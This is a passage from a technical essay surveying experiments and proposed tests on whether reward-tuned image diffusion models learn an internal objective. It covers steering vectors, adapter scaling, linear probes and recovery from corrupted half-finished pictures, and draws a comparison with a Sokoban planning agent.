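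A uniform style shift leaves the difference between the two kinds at 0.10. Pure sharpening can raise it to 0.40 at most, because it can only make existing pictures more common. A difference of 0.60 would therefore rule out both as complete explanations, provided the experimenter had sampled enough pictures from the base model to know their range.

The base model in this example already draws sea animals darker than land animals, so tuning that only exaggerated its existing tendencies would widen the difference regardless of the reward. To check for this, the experimenter could tune a second model with the rule reversed, rewarding dark land animals and bright sea animals. A model that learned this rule would draw sea animals brighter than land animals, whereas exaggeration would widen the original difference again.

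Prompts such as "a camel under water" could then show whether the brightness of the model's pictures depends on the animal or the water. The judge scores brightness according to the animal, so a camel should get a bright picture, but in training darkness went with both sea animals and water. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test in a maze, training an agent to reach a yellow line and then offering it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, so it was mostly following colour rather than shape.

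Even a perfect result on unseen animals wouldn't show whether the model had learned an objective or a habit of brightening land animals and darkening sea animals. The habit requires only a rough distinction between the two kinds, which the prompt's encoding probably provides. For a reward this simple, a model that evaluated brightness would push each picture in the same direction as a model with the habit.

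Rewarding a particular brightness would help show whether the model evaluates the score or has only learned to brighten pictures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a picture of a land animal with brightness $B$ scores $1-|B-0.80|$, and that every training picture starts out darker than 0.80. Tuning then always rewards brightening. But for the unseen prompt "a polar bear in the snow", the base model's pictures average 0.90. A habit of brightening would move them toward 1, while a model that evaluated the score would make them darker. If they came out near 0.80, the habit would be an unlikely explanation. The model might still have learned 0.80 as a fixed look for land animals, so the experimenter would also have to make the target depend on something else in the prompt.

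### Controls with the same score

The third test compares the tuned model with two simpler ways of reaching the same average score. One is to sample $k$ pictures from the base model and keep the best. The other is to change the style of all the base model's pictures in the same way, with a stock phrase or a steering vector. The experimenter adjusts $k$ and the strength of the style change until all three methods score about the same on each prompt, then compares the pictures on features the score doesn't measure, such as backgrounds, layouts and variety.

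The comparison with selection is precise. If no two pictures have exactly the same score, the best of $k$ pictures has the distribution

$$p_k(x_0\mid c)=k\,p_{\text{base}}(x_0\mid c)\,F\big(r(x_0,c)\big)^{k-1},$$

where $F(r)$ is the share of base pictures for that prompt that score $r$ or less. The factor multiplying the base probability depends only on the score. So among pictures with nearly the same score, selection leaves the mix of backgrounds and layouts as it was. The ideal optimum under a KL penalty has the same property. If the tuned model's pictures differ from base pictures with the same prompt and score, tuning has done something besides favouring higher scores.

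The existing evidence suggests that tuning usually changes the mix of images that have the same reward. In Zhang and Liu's tests, correct pictures all had the same reward but became less varied after tuning. In the comparison of aesthetic methods, AlignProp's paintings and DDPO's grassy photographs had about the same score, so at most one of those models could have matched the base model's mix. A change in the mix doesn't entirely rule out sharpening, because noise in the updates could have added random drift to it.

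The base model may almost never reach the tuned model's score, which would make $k$ impractically large. For DDPO's wolves, a score of 7 is about five standard deviations above the base model's average. A better comparison would use an early checkpoint whose average is about 6.2, only slightly above the base model's. The best of six base pictures should also reach that score if the scores follow a bell curve.

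With an adapter, the experimenter can instead reduce the strength of the tuning. In Zhang and Liu's results on GenEval's spatial relations, the Flow-GRPO adapter at half strength succeeds 59 percent of the time, and at least one of 16 base pictures is correct 60 percent of the time. Comparing the adapter's pictures with the correct base pictures would show whether the plain background and repeated layout are already present at half strength. It is best to compare them prompt by prompt, because the two methods could succeed on different prompts and still have the same average.

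Neither control can distinguish a learned objective from a repaired skill, because under both views the tuned model should draw pictures that selection and a fixed style would not produce. The comparison would mainly show how much is left for those two views to explain.

### Half-finished pictures with poor prospects

The last test, proposed earlier, checks whether the tuned model can recover from a bad start. The experimenter takes a finished picture $x_0$ with a low score, mixes it with fresh noise $x_1$ to get $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$, and has the tuned model finish denoising it. Pretraining used the same kind of mixture, so the model can process $x_t$ even if it would never have produced $x_0$.

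For example, $x_0$ could be a clear picture of a toaster to the left of a clock, with the prompt "a toaster right of a clock". GenEval's training reward gives this picture 0.75 for having both objects. A model that only added its usual background would leave the objects where they were. But the Flow-GRPO adapter's training included many wrong arrangements, so if it moved the toaster, better skill at placing objects would be enough to explain it.

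To test for a learned objective, the experimenter needs a fault that the judge penalises but that hardly ever occurred in training. One possibility is a picture with ten clocks instead of one, which would earn $1-9=-8$ under GenEval's counting reward. The experimenter could check the training records for similar pictures. If the model had only ever learned to remove a second or third clock, removing nine would be better evidence that it responds to how bad the picture is, though it might just be repeating the same correction. Testing several unrelated faults would make the evidence more convincing.

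The base model would repair some of these pictures by itself, because denoising pulls any picture toward the ones it met in pretraining. The useful measure is therefore how much more the tuned model improves the same start:

$$\rho(x_t,c)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{tuned}}\big[r(x_0',c)\mid x_t\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[r(x_0',c)\mid x_t\big],$$

where $x_0'$ is the completed picture. One completion isn't enough to estimate either average. Ren and colleagues define the quality of a half-finished picture as its expected score over all the ways of completing it, and they show pairs in which the more promising picture ends up with the lower score. The experimenter should complete each start several times with a sampler that adds noise.

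Finding good starting points could take many completions. TDPO trains a small separate network, called a critic, to predict the final score from a half-finished picture, which could identify likely failures with less computation. The critic isn't part of the generator, so its accuracy isn't evidence of what the generator represents. Its predictions could also be wrong on unusual pictures, as the CoinRun critic shows, so the experimenter would have to check them against real completions.

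The experimenter should report recovery at several intermediate values of $t$. Near $t=1$, almost nothing of the faulty picture survives, so the model draws a new one. Near $t=0$, there is too little noise for the model to move a toaster or remove a clock.

The formula for the ideal push applies to every noisy picture, so in theory an ideally tuned model would improve any start that could still be improved. In practice, tuning fits the push only on the half-finished pictures that arise in training. Lee and colleagues add that methods like DDPO and Flow-GRPO, which use only the judge's number, get noisier estimates of the push as the picture becomes cleaner. If a model failed to recover late in denoising, the reason might be poor training at those steps, even if the model had learned some estimate of the score.

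TailorPO, Ren and colleagues' method, would be an interesting test case because at each step it continues only from the more promising of two versions. A model tuned this way has had less training on unfinished images that are going badly than one tuned with DDPO, which completes every image it starts. If the TailorPO model still recovered from unfamiliar faults more often than the base model, training on similar failures would be a less likely explanation for the recovery.

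## Tests inside the network

A network that estimates the reward score while generating a picture could produce the same pictures as one that has only learned which way to adjust each kind of noisy picture, so researchers also have to examine the weights and activations. Most of the work so far has looked for where the gain in reward comes from, which leaves open whether the network evaluates anything.

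### Turning the adapter up and down

Experimenters can scale an adapter's correction to the weights, which allows a simple experiment of this kind. Zhang and Liu ran the Flow-GRPO adapter for GenEval at five strengths, with 16 seeds per prompt. The success rates on spatial relations were as follows.

| Adapter strength $\lambda$ | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
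| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 1 (tuned model) | 0.94 | 1.00 |

At half strength, the model drew nearly every relation prompt correctly at least once in 16 attempts, though only 59 percent of individual attempts succeeded. On the four sharpened skills, pass@1 also rose with $\lambda$, but pass@16 changed by at most 0.05.

The early rise in pass@16 is mostly arithmetic, as Zhang and Liu acknowledge. If the success rate on a prompt goes from 2 to 10 percent, its pass@16 goes from 0.28 to 0.81. They put more weight on the whole transition lying along one direction in weight space, but scaling any fixed correction produces a straight line, whatever the correction does. Only the steady improvement in performance along this line is informative.

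That still doesn't reveal what the correction does. For small $\lambda$, the velocity is approximately

$$v_{W+\lambda\Delta W}\approx v_W+\lambda\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial W}[\Delta W].$$

The last term is a push on the noisy picture, and $\lambda$ changes its size but not its direction. If tuning shifted the default style, half strength adds about half the new look. If tuning repaired the response to "left of", half strength gives those words about half their extra influence. If the network learned to estimate the score, half strength pushes about half as hard toward a higher estimate, much as a heavier KL penalty would. Success could rise smoothly with $\lambda$ in all three cases.

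### One fixed change for every prompt

The steering vectors described earlier put a tighter limit on what tuning needs to add. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, the vectors are the same for every prompt, seed and part of the picture. They vary only with the layer, the stage of denoising (early or late), the stream (image or text), and whether the network is processing the real prompt or the empty one that guidance uses. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, there are 188 vectors containing 288,768 numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the Flow-GRPO adapter. The researchers fitted the vectors to the tuned model's velocity without using the reward.

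The vectors recovered 90 to 96 percent of the gain in six tuned image models, including the GenEval model and one whose tuning had changed all the weights. On hard prompts, where the base model had failed with three other seeds, they recovered 98 percent of the GenEval model's gain. The researchers then froze the base model and ran Flow-GRPO with only the vectors trainable, starting from zero. The gains were 5 percent larger than those from ordinary tuning with the text reader and 4 percent larger with PickScore.

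A fixed vector is the same for good pictures and bad ones, so it can't hold an estimate of how well the current picture will score. If the steered model evaluates its pictures, the base model must already have been able to do so, and the vectors only give that evaluation more influence. This is a serious problem for the idea that tuning has to build an internal judge from scratch, but less of one for the idea that pretraining supplied something close to the judge's score. It also fits the idea that tuning repaired a skill, since the base model may have responded weakly to "left of" and the vectors strengthened that response.

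The researchers claim only that the vectors are sufficient to reach a tuned model's score. The tuned model could reach that score in another way, and the vectors don't fully reproduce its velocity. They closed 88 percent of the squared difference in velocity between the base model and the PickScore model, but only 69 percent for the text-reader model. The remaining 31 percent is unexplained, though it seems to add little to the score.

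To check whether the method would have detected a new ability, the researchers tried it on DreamBooth, a form of supervised training that teaches a generator a new subject from a few pictures. For six invented people, the vectors recovered 68 to 83 percent of the gain in facial likeness, while a LoRA adapter with the same number of parameters recovered 81 to 91 percent. On the reward-tuned image models, they found no reliable difference between the vectors and the adapter. So the method can detect some changes that need to depend on the input, though the margin is modest.

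### How the same vector changes pictures differently

In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, each patch of the picture takes in information both from the prompt and from other patches. Let $m$ be the share of a patch's attention that goes to the prompt. The network sets this share by comparing the patch's query $q$, a list of $d$ numbers, with a key for each word or other patch. If a steering vector shifts all the prompt's keys by the same amount $\delta$, the new share $m'$ satisfies

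$$\frac{m'}{1-m'}=\frac{m}{1-m}\;e^{\,q\cdot\delta/\sqrt d}.$$

Suppose two patches each start with $m=0.2$, and the exponent is 1 for a patch where a letter is forming and −0.5 for a patch of sky. Their shares become 0.40 and 0.13. The same vector makes the letter patch depend more on the prompt and the sky patch less, because their queries differ. In the real network, the keys don't all shift equally, but the effect still depends on the prompt and the picture.

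The researchers tested this route by replacing parts of the tuned models' attention with the base model's. When the picture's patches attended to the base model's encoding of the prompt, the text-reader model kept only 26 percent of its gain and the PickScore model 24 percent. When the prompt's tokens attended to the base model's encoding of the picture, both models kept at least 84 percent. Most of the gain therefore depends on a change in the prompt's encoding. If tuning had built an evaluator of the picture that worked by adjusting the prompt's encoding, the second replacement should have removed much more of the gain.

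These results don't rule out an evaluator already present in the base model, because the prompt's tokens could still receive information from the picture in the second experiment. One test would be to compute the prompt's keys and values from a different half-finished picture for the same prompt. If the gain remained, this part of the network would not need to evaluate the current picture.

The gain also comes mostly from the early steps. Added alone, the early vectors raised the text-reader score by 0.31, compared with 0.04 for the late ones. The vectors in the first 16 of the network's 24 blocks produced nearly all of the gain on lettering and about four fifths of the gain on PickScore. An estimate of the score, a better response to the prompt and a new default layout would all be most useful while the layout was still open, so the timing doesn't distinguish between them.

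### Neurons in the critic

The TDPO study includes an analysis of neurons during overoptimisation, but it mostly concerns the critic, the separate network that helps with training. Zhang and colleagues gave each of the critic's neurons an activity score,

$$A_n=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|a_n|}{\text{average of }\mathbb{E}\,|a_j|\text{ over neurons }j\text{ in the same layer}},$$

where $a_n$ is the neuron's activation. They called neurons with a score of zero dormant and the others active. The share of dormant neurons rose slowly as they tuned on the aesthetic predictor. Resetting these neurons to fresh starting values at intervals made overoptimisation worse, whereas resetting the active ones reduced it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the active neurons had fitted early training too closely and that the dormant ones somehow restrained the critic.

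In the generator, they could reset neurons only in the LoRA layers. Very few of these neurons were dormant, and resetting the dormant ones made no significant difference. Resetting the active ones wiped out much of what the model had learned, as expected, since they were nearly all of the neurons. The experiment suggests that how the critic learns affects overoptimisation. It does not test whether the generator represents a score.

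### Image generators turned into judges

A generator's features may help to predict preferences even before reward tuning. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) uses parts of a diffusion model to predict which of two noisy pictures people would prefer. However, the researchers trained the denoising network and text encoder on human choices, so the result doesn't show that the original features already contained the information needed to predict preferences. They also found that the picture features were too weakly related to the prompt, so they exaggerated the difference between the features with and without it. A probe might therefore detect a picture's general look more easily than its match to the prompt.

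Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built a similar judge from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the base model in most of the Flow-GRPO experiments. They trained it on about 800,000 comparisons and report that it is competitive with strong vision-language judges. However, its scoring part has several layers of its own, and those layers may do much of the evaluation.

Their method also allows for the fact that noise hides the differences between pictures. If the better picture's predicted score is higher by $\Delta r$, the model gives the probability that people prefer it as

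$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta r}{\sqrt{2\,(2t^2+0.01)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\Delta r=0.5$, the probability is above 0.999 for finished pictures, 0.69 halfway through denoising, and 0.60 at pure noise. Anyone looking for a score inside a generator should expect this kind of decline and report accuracy at each noise level.

### What a probe would have to predict

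A brief search found no published study that looks for a representation of reward inside a tuned image generator and then tests whether the generator uses it. Such a study could begin with a linear probe, which predicts the final score from the network's activations $h$ by

$$\hat r=w\cdot h+b .$$

The experimenter would collect half-finished pictures of animals, finish each one several times with added noise, and average the judge's scores. These averages would be the targets for fitting $w$ and $b$. The experimenter would then test whether the probe can predict scores for pictures of toasters and other subjects that appear in neither the tuning prompts nor the probe's training data.

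The probe would also have to predict which of several pictures for the same prompt will score highest. The base model does far better on GenEval's single-object prompts than on its spatial-relation prompts, so a probe could look quite accurate by detecting only the kind of prompt, without using any information about the picture in progress.

The base model is an essential control. The experimenter should give the base and tuned models the same noisy pictures and fit a separate probe to each model. It would also help to fit probes for judges not used in tuning.

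| Result on held-out subjects | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Both models predict the score equally well | The information was already there, though tuning may have given it more influence |
| The tuned model predicts only its own judge's score better | Tuning added information about that judge |
| The tuned model predicts every judge's score better | Its features describe pictures better in general |

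A linear probe is especially likely to find the aesthetic predictor's score in both the base and tuned models, because it could recover that score from any generator with features like CLIP's. Judges' mistakes, such as the GenEval detector's rejection of purple toy bears, would be a better target. If a probe of the tuned model predicted such mistakes on new subjects and a probe of the base model didn't, the tuned model would contain information about the judge itself and not only about good pictures.

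### Changing the estimate

Even if a probe succeeded, the experimenter would still have to change the estimate to find out whether the network uses it. Adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations and checking whether the score rises would not be enough, because the steering vectors already raise scores this way and contain no estimate for any particular picture.

A fall in the score after a push in the opposite direction would be even weaker evidence, because a large enough push in almost any direction probably makes the image worse. Replacing the fitted steering vectors for PickScore with random vectors of the same lengths lowered the score by 4.7 points, whereas the fitted vectors had raised it by 1.4.

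The method could also miss a real objective. If the network follows the gradient of an estimate $\hat V$, adding a constant $k$ to the estimate has no effect, because

$$\nabla(\hat V+k)=\nabla\hat V .$$

A more informative experiment would swap the estimates of two pictures. Suppose the prompt is "a toaster right of a clock", and half-finished picture A has the objects the right way round while B has them reversed. The experimenter gives A the part of B's activations that lies along $w$,

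$$h_A'=h_A+\frac{w\cdot(h_B-h_A)}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

and does the reverse for B. If the network uses the estimate to decide whether a layout needs correcting, it should now tend to rearrange A and leave B alone. The two changes cancel on average, so a general shift in style can't explain the result.

The direction $w$ might represent the toaster's position instead of the score. Repeating the swap with "a toaster left of a clock" would test this, because that prompt reverses which picture is better. If $w$ represents the score, it should also affect the number of giraffes and the spelling of signs. Swaps along random directions would show how much of the effect is ordinary disruption, and repeating the experiment in the base model would show how much tuning added.

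A less precise method is to swap the activations of whole layers between models. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) did this with a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and a version tuned on human preferences. The middle layers had the most influence on whether the model's behaviour agreed with those preferences. This shows where tuning had its effect, but a changed style or a repaired skill could produce the same result. Only a narrower intervention could show that those layers represent a score.

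### The example of a Sokoban-playing agent

Researchers have attempted a fuller set of tests on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. A careless push can make a level impossible to finish, so looking ahead helps. Its *model-free* training didn't give the agent an explicit model of what its moves would do. It could have learned to plan anyway, or only to respond well to familiar positions, which is much like the question about image generators.

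*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses probes to look for concepts that a plan would need, and interventions built around shortcuts for the agent or a box. It also examines whether these concepts emerged during training together with behaviour that looked like planning. Further checks used larger probes, agents of different sizes, another type of network and another game, Mini Pacman.

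Much of this would carry over to image generators. An experimenter could save the model at several points in tuning and test whether a readable estimate of the score appears at about the same time as the ability to recover from unfamiliar faults. If the model could recover long before the estimate appeared, the estimate could hardly be the cause. Repeating the work with other base models and judges would show whether the result was specific to one model or judge.

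Evidence that the network compares alternatives would be harder to get. A Sokoban plan is a series of separate moves that researchers can check against what the agent does next, but a half-finished picture is a single point in a continuous space, and the sampler doesn't list the pictures it might become. The closest equivalent would be a noisy picture that ends up with the toaster on the left about half the time and on the right otherwise. The experimenter could look for separate score estimates for the two layouts, then raise the estimate for the wrong one. If the picture then usually ended up with that layout, the network would probably be comparing the two. If there were no separate estimates, the model could still have a learned objective in the looser sense that it estimates one score and acts on it.

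The Sokoban study also examines whether the agent refines its plan with more computation at test time. An ordinary image generator passes only the noisy picture from one denoising step to the next, not the network's activations. The network would therefore have to recompute any estimate of the score at each step, or the estimate would have to be present in the picture itself. Adding steps wouldn't be a clean test of planning, because smaller steps also follow the velocity more accurately, and that alone might improve the picture.
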